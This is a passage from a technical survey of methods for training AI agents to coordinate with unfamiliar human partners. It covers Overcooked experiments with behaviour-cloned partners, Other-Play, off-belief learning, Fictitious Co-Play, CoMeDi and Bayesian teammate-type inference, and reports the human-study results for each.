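| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for different jobs | 17 | Mostly close to average human play |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks can block each other on a loop | 16 | Mostly close to average human play |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve a soup alone | 12 | Well below it |
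| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over a counter is quicker than carrying them | 15 | Well below it |

They then divided each kitchen's games at random into two sets and trained a clone on each. One clone became the agent's training partner, and the other served as the human proxy in tests, so that the agent would face an unfamiliar partner. Each clone is a small neural network that takes in 64 facts about the current state of the kitchen, such as the position of the nearest onion, and gives a probability for each of the six actions. Clones sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers had them take a random action after three timesteps in the same place.

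The clone counts as part of the environment, so training is a single-agent problem. In most kitchens, an agent that started training with a competent clone let the clone earn the points and never learned to cook well. Carroll and colleagues therefore began with self-play, in which the agent plays with a copy of itself, and gradually replaced the copy with the clone. They skipped the self-play stage in Forced Coordination, where an agent can't earn points without acting. Dizdarević and colleagues later used the same schedule in Hanabi, with one or two clones in three-player games.

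### Scores with clones and with people

Carroll and colleagues compared this agent with one trained by self-play and one trained by population-based training, in which three agents practised with one another and altered copies of the best replaced the worst. They also tested a clone as an agent. They trained a reference agent with the test proxy to see what an agent with a perfect model of its partner could score.

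When paired with the human proxy, the self-play and population-trained agents scored far lower than with agents like themselves, and they struggled to match the clone's score. The agent trained with a clone scored much higher, closer to the reference agent. However, the test favoured this agent because the researchers built the training clone and the proxy in the same way from the same batch of games, so the two probably resembled each other more than either resembled a real person.

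Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one of the three trained agents. The type of agent had a significant effect on the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). The agent trained with a clone scored higher than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01). It scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the other two agents in the remaining kitchens. In some cases, it and its human partner also scored significantly higher than two people playing together, which an agent that only imitates people would be unlikely to achieve.

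The lead over self-play is less certain when all the games are counted. Carroll and colleagues left out 41 games, including many in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what would break it. Those games are relevant because robots outside a laboratory will also meet people who test them. With the games restored, the difference from self-play narrowly missed significance (p = .06), while the difference from population-based training remained significant (p < .01).

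The researchers' informal observations suggest where the extra points came from. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-trained agents usually played as if everyone would move in one direction during a given part of the task. People had no such preference, so the agents kept colliding with them until they gave way. The agent trained with a clone kept to the shorter route when carrying a dish to a finished soup, even with a person in the way, but it tended to adopt the person's direction when carrying onions. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agent trained with a clone used both pots, but self-play agents used only the top one. They stood waiting for a person to collect the soup from it even though the person had started to fill the bottom pot.

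### When the model of people is wrong

Carroll and colleagues also built agents that search for a good plan instead of learning one. The search was so slow that they could test it in only two kitchens. It also required a deterministic partner, so they had each clone always take its most probable action. A planner given the proxy's exact policy did well, but one that used the training clone as its model of the proxy often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing.

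One wrong prediction is enough to cause such a loop. The planner might wait for its partner to step aside when the partner's most probable action is to stand still. Nothing in the kitchen changes, so both repeat the same choices at every later timestep. The agent trained by reinforcement learning had an equally inaccurate model, but its partners acted with some randomness, which can break a deadlock.

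Small errors also add up over a long game. If a clone's action differs from the person's in one timestep out of 100, the chance that they agree throughout a 400-timestep game is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or less than 2%. After the first difference, the agent may be in a situation it never met in training. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, use a bound that expresses the same problem. Suppose the two differ with probability at most δ at each timestep, no reward is larger than R in size, and each timestep's reward counts γ times as much as the one before. The agent's expected scores with the clone and with the person then differ by at most

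2δR / (1 − γ)².

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this comes to 200R, the difference between the worst and best possible scores. A clone's being right 99% of the time therefore doesn't by itself guarantee any particular score, although the clone may work well in practice.

The clones in Overcooked were poor models of people in two layouts, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is why the agent gained no clear lead there. Yu and colleagues found a more general gap when they plotted each player's share of the onions placed in pots against their share of the deliveries. The clones' games covered only a narrow part of the range that people's games did. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) addresses this by replacing the single clone with a generative model of human players, from which a designer can draw many different partners.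 If human data is scarce, the designer can first train the model on simulated players and then adjust it to real ones.

Training with a wider range of partners does not prepare an agent for people who change as they play. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) distinguishes open-loop models of people, whose actions do not depend on the robot, from interactive models, which respond to it. Carroll and colleagues' clone responds to the agent's position but has no memory. It cannot learn, for example, to keep clear of the route that a self-play agent in Cramped Room always takes to the serving area with soup. People did learn this, which probably helped the inflexible self-play agents most and may explain why the differences between agents were smaller with people than with the proxy. In repeated Overcooked games described in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people delivered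 a growing share of the dishes while the team's score stayed about the same, so a clone trained on their first games would have misrepresented how they later divided the work.

### Does the partner have to resemble people?

Carroll and colleagues raise an alternative explanation for their results. A clone acts more randomly than a self-play partner, so it exposes the agent to a wider variety of situations. The agent may have become robust because of this variety, not because the clone resembled people.

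Carroll and colleagues think this is unlikely for two reasons. First, population-based training should also make agents robust, yet it failed in the same way as self-play. Second, planners can work out what to do in any situation, even an unfamiliar one, and they also did badly when they assumed the wrong model of their partner. The first reason is fairly weak, because a population of three agents offers little variety. The second is stronger, but the evidence for it comes from only two kitchens. Carroll and colleagues accept that training in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost score, and they propose training one agent on arbitrary kitchens to test this.

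Later evidence strengthens the rival explanation. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, illustrate it with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights an odd-numbered or even-numbered bulb depending on the animal, so Bob can always name the animal from the bulb and the players need no convention. Self-play agents still failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that his own Alice lit.

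Gessler and colleagues then tested whether the same thing happens in the five kitchens. They paired separately trained agents, saved situations from those games, and started more self-play from those situations. The agents never trained with one another, so they could not develop a shared convention. Even so, the average cross-play score rose from 96 to 198 in Coordination Ring, from 138 to 193 in Forced Coordination and from 59 to 140 in Counter Circuit. In the other two kitchens, ordinary self-play agents already worked well together. Unfamiliar situations therefore explain much of the apparent clash of conventions, at least between programs. Agents trained with human clones have the same weakness. When Gessler and colleagues played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had released, including the one trained on human data, leaving plates on several counters stopped the agents from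 making progress.

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) ran essentially the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had proposed. They trained a single agent by self-play on a very large range of generated kitchens, leaving out the original five, and tested it with 80 people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The agent had no human data and had never seen either kitchen, but it scored higher than an agent trained in the test kitchen with a varied population of partners. It also collided with people less than any other agent in the study and received their best overall ratings. The highest-scoring agent was trained by a self-play method that adds random actions to the training partner's behaviour and teaches the agent to predict what its partner will do, which fits the idea that a noisy partner is useful in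 itself.

Training on varied kitchens does not remove conventions altogether. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a task in which two agents must stand on the same one of two goals. With new partners and new goal positions, agents trained only on varied layouts scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners. Agents trained with both kinds of variety also scored higher when playing Overcooked with 73 people.

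None of these experiments compares a clone of human players with an equally erratic partner that does not resemble them. Carroll and colleagues' results therefore show that training with a clone is better than plain self-play, but not how much of the benefit comes from the human data rather than from the partner's erratic play.

### Hidden preferences

A clone copies what people did without representing why they did it. Yu and colleagues show why this matters with a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where cooks can make the usual onion soup or a soup from three tomatoes, each worth 20 points. Tomato soup cooks faster, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup is the better choice. A soup that mixes onions and tomatoes is worth nothing.

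Yu and colleagues first trained a population of agents by self-play, and they all learned to cook only onion soup. An agent trained with that population learned the same. When its partner began a tomato soup, perhaps because the partner disliked onions, the agent added an onion and ruined the soup. More self-play partners of this kind would not have helped, because they would all have pursued the same points.

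Yu and colleagues therefore give the simulated person a hidden reward R_w, while the agent pursues the game's reward, and train the two together until they approximately reach an equilibrium. The hidden reward is a weighted sum of events:

R_w = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …,

where φₖ records whether event k has just happened and wₖ measures how much the person likes or dislikes it. For Distant Tomato, the weight on picking up a tomato could be 0, 10 or 20, and the weight on serving a soup could be −10 or 0. Yu and colleagues drew weights at random, trained 36 simulated people with them, and kept the 18 whose behaviour differed most. They added 18 ordinary partners that pursued the game's own reward, and trained the final agent with all 36. The agent has a memory, so it can work out during a game what kind of partner it has.

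They also prove that every policy that depends only on the current situation has a hidden reward that reproduces it. The proof is short for a game with a single move. Let π(a) be the probability that the person takes action a, and set R_w(a) = α log π(a). Suppose the person maximises expected hidden reward plus α times entropy, a measure of how varied their choices are. The probabilities that maximise this sum are proportional to exp(R_w(a)/α), which equals π(a).

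The result is so general that it doesn't distinguish a preference from a mistake. A cook who keeps leaving dishes on the counter by accident has the same hidden reward as one who likes them there. The distinction doesn't affect the agent's training, which takes the partner's behaviour as given and rewards only points. But a cook would presumably want help with dishes left out by accident and not with those left out on purpose.

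The method worked well with partners that had strong preferences. With a scripted partner that kept putting tomatoes in the pot, the new agent scored about 278, compared with 16 to 23 for three agents trained without hidden rewards. With Carroll and colleagues' behavior-cloned models of human players, which cooked only onions, it scored higher in one of three kitchens and about the same in the other two.

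Yu and colleagues then tested the four agents with 60 people, 12 in each of five kitchens. People first played freely and ranked the agents, and then tried to score as many points as possible. They clearly preferred the new agent in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where another agent ranked higher. In Distant Tomato, only the new agent added a tomato to a pot that already held tomatoes, on average 1.4 times per game, and it also spoiled fewer soups.

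Yet it did not earn more points in that kitchen. When people were playing for points, it averaged 332 in one position and 306 in the other, while the best of its rivals averaged 351 and 321. As Yu and colleagues recognise, someone who wants a high score can cook onions to suit the agent, and the score then doesn't show that the person did the adapting. In a kitchen with three kinds of order, where using a third pot was worthwhile, the new agent did earn more, with 383 points compared with 317 to 324 for its rivals.

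The method is also limited because a designer has to list the events people might care about, and because the simulated people never change their behaviour in response to the agent.

### Partners who adapt in return

In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) train agents with partners that do respond. In their version of Overcooked, two cooks can make any of three salads, but each must add an ingredient to the same one, and they cannot talk. They repeat the task several times in a row.

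Training has three levels. At level 0, hand-designed cooks act without regard to their partner. At level 1, simulated people train with these cooks and learn to adjust to whichever one they meet. At level 2, the agent trains with the level-1 people, who no longer learn but still respond to what the agent does. Because each level trains only with finished policies from the level below, the agent and its partner cannot develop private conventions, as agents that learn together often do.

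Biswas and colleagues trained six agent designs, first only with fixed cooks and separately with adaptive partners, and tested them with adaptive partners they had not trained with. The designs succeeded in 35–63% of attempts after training with fixed cooks and in 68–92% after training with adaptive partners. Every design improved, so the choice of training partner mattered more than the details of the agent. In a study with 25 people, Biswas and colleagues' agent completed 79.6% of dishes, compared with 52.0% for the strongest existing method (p = .024). The success rate of Biswas and colleagues' agent rose over each series of five attempts, while the other agent's stayed flat.

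Much of this improvement came from the agent choosing first, which it learned to do because the level-1 people had learned to wait until their partner's choice was clear. It chose first in about 80% of attempts, and its simulated partner adopted the choice in 84% of those. In a harder version, where some partners could not make every salad, the agent learned to pick up one ingredient and watch the reaction. If the partner could not use it, the agent switched to a suitable salad 61% of the time, but only 21% of the attempts in which it switched succeeded.

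An agent trained this way is solving the steering problem, because its training partners change their plans in response to its own. This does little harm when every salad is equally acceptable. But the level-1 people learned from programs rather than human data, and they have no preferred salad. Biswas and colleagues leave partners modelled on real people and partly shared goals to future work. In Distant Tomato, an agent trained with partners that adapt so readily would probably learn to put the first onion in the pot before anyone could reach the tomatoes.

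## Preparing for unknown partners without human data

Recording people is expensive, and a new setting may have no recordings. Researchers have tried two opposite ways to prepare an agent for strangers without this data. One is to train the agent to avoid arbitrary conventions, so that a stranger has none to guess. The other is to train it with partners that follow many different conventions, in the hope that one of these will resemble the convention a person follows.

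### Other-Play and the odd lever

Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. If they choose the same lever, they receive the amount written on it, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers are marked 1.0 and one is marked 0.9. An agent trained through self-play learns to pull one of the 1.0 levers and scores 1.0 with its own copy, but agents from separate training runs often settle on different levers. They match only one time in nine, for an average score of about 0.11. Hu and colleagues point out that two strangers can both find the 0.9 lever because it is the only one with that value, although methods that maximise a team's score with itself never choose it.

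Their training method, Other-Play, does. It relies on symmetries, which are ways of relabelling a game's situations, observations and actions that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping two of the 1.0 levers is a symmetry, but swapping a 1.0 lever with the 0.9 lever is not. Self-play maximises J(π¹, π²). Other-Play instead maximises

the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all symmetries φ,

where φ(π²) is the partner's policy after relabelling. Suppose both players pull the 0.9 lever with probability q. Relabelling leaves that lever alone but spreads the partner's other choices evenly over the nine 1.0 levers, so the average reward is 0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9. This is 0.11 when q = 0 and 0.9 when q = 1, and it never exceeds 0.9 in between.

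The designer gives each agent its own random relabelling at the start of every training game. For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues shuffled the colours separately for each player. A hint of "red" then cannot come to mean "play your newest card" unless "blue" means the same. They also prove that if one of two designers uses Other-Play, the other cannot do better than to use it too, as long as the game has no labels that both could rely on.

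Other-Play blocks only conventions that break a symmetry, and the designer has to list the symmetries beforehand. One of the trained Hanabi agents used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card. This convention is arbitrary, but Other-Play allows it because it treats all colours alike. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a similar problem in a game with two levers and two rounds. Players who match in the first round can both repeat their choice or both switch. Either rule is optimal under Other-Play, but a player who repeats will fail to match a partner who switches.

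### Off-belief learning

In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) try to control the inferences players draw from each other's actions. In Hanabi, for example, a hint that a card is green is reliable with any partner, but the inference that the card is also playable depends on a shared convention.

Off-belief learning starts with a fixed policy π₀, usually one that acts at random. At each move, the agent assumes that all past actions came from π₀ and that all future actions will come from π₁, the policy it is learning. A random player's hints reveal nothing about intentions, so an agent told that a card is green learns only that the card is green. But because it expects sensible play from then on, it still has a reason to give hints that its partner can use.

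A small game shows what this achieves. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can decline to guess, for 0.5 points.

Self-play agents use the light as a code, which deducts no points, and earn 10 when paired with their own copies. About half of the separate runs learn the opposite code, so agents from different runs lose 10 about as often as they earn it. An off-belief Bob treats the light as random, which makes a guess worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0 on average, so he declines to guess. Alice can foresee this, so she removes the barrier and earns 10 − 5 = 5, more than any other option gives her. Ten separately trained off-belief agents earned 5 in every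 pairing.

This works only if the agent treats the past and the future differently. If Alice learned a best response to a random Bob, she would end the game immediately, because a random Bob would make no use of seeing the pet.

For a given π₀, training has only one correct result. At the last move of the game, π₀ determines what a player should believe about anything hidden, and therefore the value of each action. A formula then turns these values into a probability for each action, as the piKL rule does when its anchor favours no action. Once the last move is determined, the move before it can be worked out in the same way, and so on back to the start.

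The resulting policy, called level 1, can then replace the random policy. A level-2 agent interprets past actions as those of a level-1 player, who gives useful information and makes good moves. If its partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner knows of a problem. Level 3 interprets actions as those of a level-2 player, and so on. Each level therefore adds conventions, in an order that separate designers can reproduce. In Hanabi, level 1 scored almost 21 out of 25 when paired with a copy of itself. When paired with a model trained to imitate human players, every level that Hu and colleagues tested did better than Other-Play.

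Off-belief learning guarantees a unique result only in games where players take turns, and that result can be a bad one. In the driving game, where both drivers choose at once, off-belief learning is the same as self-play and could settle on either side. A designer can have the drivers choose in turn and hide the first driver's choice from the second, but the second driver then assumes that the first chose at random and has no reason to prefer either side. The first driver expects this and has no preference either, so each picks a side at random and they crash half the time.

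### The labels people use

People often solve such problems with labels and focal points, which both methods discard. Schelling's students could meet at Grand Central Terminal because they all knew it stood out. If every meeting place in New York were equally convenient, Other-Play would shuffle them all, and the agent would have to pick one at random.

Hu and colleagues explicitly define zero-shot coordination as a problem in which the players share no meaningful labels, so Schelling's problem is outside its scope. This assumption is reasonable for programs from companies that share only the rules of a game, but it doesn't describe people well.

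Suppose someone paints one of the nine 1.0 levers red. If a person pulls the red lever with probability r and the 0.9 lever with probability s, an agent's expected reward is r for pulling red and 0.9s for pulling the 0.9 lever, so it should pull red whenever r is greater than 0.9s. Other-Play can choose red only if the designer decides that the red lever is not interchangeable with the other eight. The red lever is then unique and has a reward of 1.0. To list the symmetries, the designer must therefore judge which differences people notice, and may need human data to do so, although the method was meant to work without it.

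Some signals have meanings that are easier to guess. People without a common language point at what they want, or hold up three fingers to ask for three of something. In *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) describe actions and observations by their features and train networks that process the two together. This makes an agent more likely to choose a signal that resembles what it stands for. The agents coordinated with people even though they had not been trained on human data. Resemblance would not help people settle on Grand Central as a meeting place, though.

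Language models have learned many human associations, but they do not apply them consistently. In one game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), agents could coordinate either on an option with a distinctive meaning or on one that stood out in the game's structure. Separate agents chose inconsistently between the two. In another test, renaming two signals from "light on" and "light off" to "red light" and "blue light" made GPT models more likely to reveal the hidden information directly.

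Evidence from people who have played with Other-Play agents is mixed. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points in Hanabi with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. However, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) describes an Other-Play agent as known for poor ratings from people. According to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), agents with hand-written rules based on human conventions score slightly lower, but people regard them as better teammates.

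### Fictitious Co-Play

The second strategy accepts that strangers will have conventions and exposes the agent to many of them. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) did this for Overcooked with a two-stage method called Fictitious Co-Play. They first trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random starting numbers, and saved each one before training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end. They then froze these 96 partners and trained a new agent as a best response to all of them. Because the partners no longer learn, the agent has to adjust to them.

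The 32 runs provide different conventions, such as which way two cooks step when they meet. The older versions provide different levels of skill without extra training. Without them, soups delivered per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a clone of human players and from 8.6 to 1.0 with untrained partners. The older versions probably help partly because people spent little of their time moving, which an agent trained only with skilled partners rarely sees. Varying the partners' network designs helped only when the older versions were missing.

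Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games with a random sequence of agents and kitchens, and after every second game they said which of their last two partners they preferred. Across the five kitchens, people scored highest with the Fictitious Co-Play agent (p < .001 against every other agent) and preferred it to all the others. These included one trained with a clone of human players, as in Carroll and colleagues' method. The Fictitious Co-Play agent also used both cooking pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

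### Searching for conventions that clash

A population of self-play agents may contain the same convention many times and miss others, as in the matrix game from *ConventionPlay*. Rewarding partners for acting differently does not reliably fix this. For example, two pairs of cooks may take different routes but divide the work in the same way, so a cook from one pair can work well with a cook from the other.

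Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, therefore measure difference by cross-play. Suppose an agent knows a set of conventions D and meets a person who follows a new one, π. The best it can do with D is the highest J(π, π*) for any π* in D. Adding π to the set raises this to J(π, π), a gain of

J(π, π) − max J(π, π*).

The CoMeDi method builds a set of conventions one at a time. At each step, it searches for a convention that scores well when paired with itself and badly when paired with whichever earlier convention is most compatible with it.

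In one of Sarkar and colleagues' test games, a team can score in two incompatible ways. The first depends only on one player's first move and the other player's last move, and the second requires every move to be right. A method that rewards different actions almost always found the first way twice, because many sequences of moves lead to it. CoMeDi found the first way and then consistently found the second. They argue that off-belief learning would stay with the first way at every level, so its separate runs would work well together but not with people who used the second.

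Minimising cross-play scores also rewards sabotage. In one Overcooked example, a cook starts by putting a plate in an odd place. Its usual partner picks the plate up, and the two then cook normally. If the plate stays where it is, the cook treats its partner as a stranger and ruins the game. The pair scores well together and badly with everyone else, even though it hasn't found a new way to cook. An agent that trains with this pair learns about a partner that behaves unlike any person.

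CoMeDi prevents this with mixed-play. For a random part of each game, the program chooses every action from either the new convention or an old one. Then, without warning, it lets the new convention control both players and rewards them for scoring. A cook who finds the plate untouched may therefore be about to play with its usual partner, and sabotage would cost it points. With J_M as the score in this last phase, training maximises

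J(π, π) − αJ(π, π*) + βJ_M(π, π*).

Sarkar and colleagues tested different values of the weight β in a game where two players on a short line try to land on the same spot, and stepping off the line ends the game with a penalty. With β = 0, a player stepped off in 16% of games between the new convention and the earlier one. With β = 0.5, this never happened, and the new convention got a perfect score when paired with itself. With β = 1, the new convention got a perfect score with the earlier one in 24% of games, so the two had become too similar. Mixed-play can also fail if players can signal without lowering their score, because they can then repeat their secret greeting at every step.

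For the human study, Sarkar and colleagues trained one agent on eight conventions and tested it with 25 people recruited online. Each person played two 40-second games with each of four agents, first in Cramped Room and then in Coordination Ring.

| Partner in Coordination Ring | Average score |
|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 3.68 |
| Expert human | 3.25 |
| CoMeDi without mixed-play | 2.48 |
| Agent trained with partners rewarded for acting differently | 2.24 |
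| Self-play | 2.08 |

CoMeDi was the only agent to beat the expert human's average in this kitchen (p = .045), and it beat the other agents by a wide margin (p < .001). The comparison with the expert is much weaker. A separate group of eight people played with the expert, in person and after playing with all the agents. The groups may have differed in skill, although the extra practice should have helped the expert's partners. In Cramped Room, where conventions matter less, CoMeDi beat the expert again, as did the version without mixed-play.

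Sarkar and colleagues also checked which of the eight conventions people's games resembled. In Coordination Ring, 20 of the 25 people mostly followed the first convention, which came from ordinary self-play, but nobody followed a single convention throughout. The agent has no memory, so it can abandon a pattern it has established with a person. One participant wrote that "you get into a flow, which the AI breaks after a while".

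### Is human data worth collecting?

Strouse and colleagues' agent, trained without human data, outperformed a rival trained with it. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* reports the opposite result for the same two methods. Differences between the two studies could explain the disagreement.

| | Fictitious Co-Play study (2021) | Generative agents study (2024) |
|---|---|---|
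| People | 114 | 80 |
| Kitchens | The five original ones | Counter Circuit and a new one with onion and tomato soup |
| Human play recorded per kitchen | 6,000 timesteps, half of them used to train the rival agent's partner | About 15,000–18,000 timesteps |
| Partners for Fictitious Co-Play | 96, from 32 runs | 24, from 8 runs |
| Better agent with people | Fictitious Co-Play | The agent trained with a human clone |

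In each study, the losing method had less to work with than it did in the other study. Strouse and colleagues' clones were also weaker than Carroll and colleagues' in Counter Circuit, one of the two kitchens in the later study. The studies used different networks and training algorithms too, so neither isolates the value of human data.

The 2024 study introduced GAMMA, which draws training partners from a generative model. An encoder summarises a player's style in 16 numbers, and a decoder predicts the player's next action from those numbers and the game so far. Drawing new numbers produces a new partner, which may blend several styles. The model can learn from simulated agents alone, or the designer can add human data and draw styles from around the human average.

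Maximum-entropy population (MEP) trains a population of partners with an added reward for varied behaviour.

| Agent | Human data | Counter Circuit | Onion and tomato kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | No | 26 | 34 |
| CoMeDi | No | 57 | 27 |
| MEP | No | 76 | 64 |
| Trained with a human clone | Yes | 54 | 85 |
| GAMMA with MEP partners | No | 81 | 88 |
| GAMMA with MEP partners and human data | Yes | 91 | 93 |

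The choice of simulated partners mattered more than whether human data was used. In Counter Circuit, MEP clearly beat the agent trained with a human clone. In the new kitchen, the clone-trained agent did so well that the best version of GAMMA was not significantly better (p = .43). Adding human data to GAMMA with MEP partners raised its score by 10 points in one kitchen and 5 in the other.

Human data seems most valuable when the simulated partners miss something that people do. CoMeDi's partners in the new kitchen never learned to use tomatoes. According to the study, CoMeDi did not include both onion and tomato soup because cooks making different soups can spoil a pot beyond recovery. Mixed-play may be partly responsible, since a new convention loses points if it starts from a spoiled pot. If so, this safeguard against sabotage can also exclude legitimate conventions that clash badly. GAMMA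 could not make up for this omission when it learned from CoMeDi's partners, and scored only 35.

### Too many conventions, or no way to choose

A population also becomes harder to build as the number of possible conventions grows. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which four agents start in the middle of a grid and must each reach a different goal. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the goals. Even if 32 self-play runs each settled on an assignment at random, they would miss about six of the 24 on average.

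Most existing methods scored more than 940 in this task with their own copies but failed in cross-play, where they were paired with agents from other training runs. Fictitious Co-Play scored 236 in cross-play, and GAMMA scored 146. A faster training method scored 131. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*. It trains the agent with a copy of itself that sometimes acts at random, so it doesn't need to train a population of partners. Yan and colleagues report that training an MEP agent for one Overcooked kitchen can take over 15 hours, compared with less than one for self-play. But a copy that makes random mistakes still follows the same assignment of goals, so the agent doesn't practice with partners that follow a different one.

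Kang and colleagues instead penalise the training partners for going near randomly chosen states. A partner that has to avoid the usual route finds another way to do the task. The main agent trains with these partners and with copies of itself, without information about which states the partners are avoiding. Blocking an essential state, such as the one where a cook picks up a plate, would make a partner useless, so the program gradually chooses such states less often. The method scored 957 in cross-play, but the unfamiliar partners in that test were produced by the same method, which makes them easier to work with than a person who has their own habits.

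Other-Play has a different problem when no option stands out. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026), two agents try to choose the same card from five equally good ones. They see the cards in different orders and colours, so they cannot agree on "green" or "leftmost", and no card differs from the rest as the odd lever did. Without further information, they match one time in five.

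In the card game, people would look at a card and follow each other's gaze. Benintendi and colleagues give their agents a similar cue for seven steps before the choice. Each agent sees where its partner's attention was one step earlier and learns to attend to the objects its partner will attend to next. This produced the highest cross-play scores in the card game, a foraging task and a version of Overcooked. But the agents read their partner's attention directly from its network, whereas an agent working with a person would have to estimate it from what the person looks at or does.

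## Working out a partner's convention during play

An agent that has practised with many conventions still has to work out which one its current partner follows. Sarkar and colleagues' cooking agent had no memory to help it do this. Other agents watch their partner and adapt their play, either within a game or from one game to the next.

### The ad hoc teamwork challenge

Stone and colleagues introduced ad hoc teamwork with the example of strangers in a park who rush to help an injured cyclist. They need to call an ambulance and find a doctor, but they don't know who has a phone or first-aid training, and they don't all speak the same language. Stone and colleagues challenged researchers to build an agent that could join such a group and work well with it, provided that each member could contribute to the task.

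They also proposed a test for comparing two candidate agents:

1. Draw a task, and draw a team that can do it to a minimum standard from a pool of possible teammates.
2. Remove one member of the team at random.
3. Put each candidate in the empty place in turn and record the team's score.
4. Repeat with other tasks and teams. The candidate with the higher total is the better teammate.

The candidates may know what kinds of teammate the pool contains, but not which ones they are playing with. The result applies only to that pool, since an agent that does best among skilled players may do worst among beginners. The test also measures only the team's score, so an agent that makes its teammates adjust to it can win as easily as one that adjusts to them.

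Stone and colleagues suggested giving an agent a set of tools, each suited to one class of teammate, and a way to recognise which class it is working with. Many later methods follow this plan.

### Reasoning about types

A type is a complete guess about the partner's policy. The agent starts with a probability for every type and applies Bayes' rule after each action it observes:

new P(type) ∝ P(action | type, situation) × old P(type).

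Suppose an agent shares a ring-shaped kitchen with a partner who is equally likely to prefer moving clockwise or anticlockwise, and who follows that preference 80% of the time. When the partner moves clockwise, a clockwise preference gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and an anticlockwise preference gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The probability that the partner prefers clockwise is now 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.80, and a second clockwise move raises it to 0.94. Each clockwise move multiplies the odds of a clockwise preference by four, and each anticlockwise move divides them by four.

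The agent then chooses the action with the highest expected value, given these probabilities. Suppose that moving in the same direction as the partner earns 1 point, a collision loses 3, and waiting earns nothing. Moving clockwise is better than waiting only if the probability that the partner's next move is clockwise is above 0.75. After the partner makes one clockwise move, that probability is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so the agent waits. After two, it is about 0.76, so the agent moves clockwise.

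Now suppose the partner has no preference and just takes the shorter route, which is clockwise half the time. Neither type fits, but the agent is seldom undecided. After ten moves, there is a 75% chance that the partner has gone one way at least two more times than the other, which makes the agent at least 94% sure of a preference the partner doesn't have. If the agent acts on this belief, it loses an average of 1 point per move, while waiting would lose none.

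Bayes' rule only compares the types that the designer supplies, so a type with a high probability fits the partner better than the others do but may still fit badly. Adding a third type that moves either way with equal probability would help. If all three types start out equally likely and the partner makes five moves in each direction, the third type's probability rises to 0.82. But a designer can't foresee every habit that might need its own type.

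### PLASTIC

In *Making Friends on the Fly*, Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2017) built this kind of reasoning into an algorithm called PLASTIC. Before meeting a new team, the agent learns about each past team, and a designer can add hand-written teammate types. During play, the agent repeatedly acts, observes its teammates and updates the probability that they resemble each known team.

Barrett and colleagues replaced Bayes' rule because it permanently eliminates any type that gives an observed action a probability of zero. A type that has predicted a teammate correctly 99 times can vanish after one mistake, while a type that guesses at random survives. PLASTIC uses a gentler update:

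new weight = (1 − η × loss) × old weight, where loss = 1 − P(action | type),

and η is at most 0.5. A single wrong prediction now removes at most a fraction η of a type's weight. With η = 0.1, a type that predicts with certainty and is right 99 times out of 100 keeps 90% of its weight. A type that gives each of five actions a probability of 0.2 keeps only 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%.

The gentler update is slower. In the ring-shaped kitchen, with η = 0.1, the agent would need to see 22 clockwise moves to become as sure as Bayes' rule makes it after one. The update can also favour overconfident types. If a partner moves randomly, going clockwise 60% of the time, a type that always predicts clockwise has an average loss of 0.40, while the correct type has an average loss of 0.48. The update can therefore fail to find the true type when partners act randomly, although Barrett and colleagues describe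 it as guaranteed to do so if the set contains that type.

PLASTIC–Model, one of two versions of PLASTIC, learns to predict each past team's actions and then plans by simulating many possible futures. For each simulated future, it draws one type according to the current probabilities, so its plans take account of its uncertainty. Barrett and colleagues tested it in a game where four predators chase a prey on a 20 × 20 grid, counting how often the team caught the prey in 500 steps. With two kinds of teammate whose behaviour the agent knew, the team made 15.1 and 14.5 catches, compared with 6.1 and 2.6 when the agent copied its teammates, so copying was not the best response, as with the drivers who sometimes lapse.

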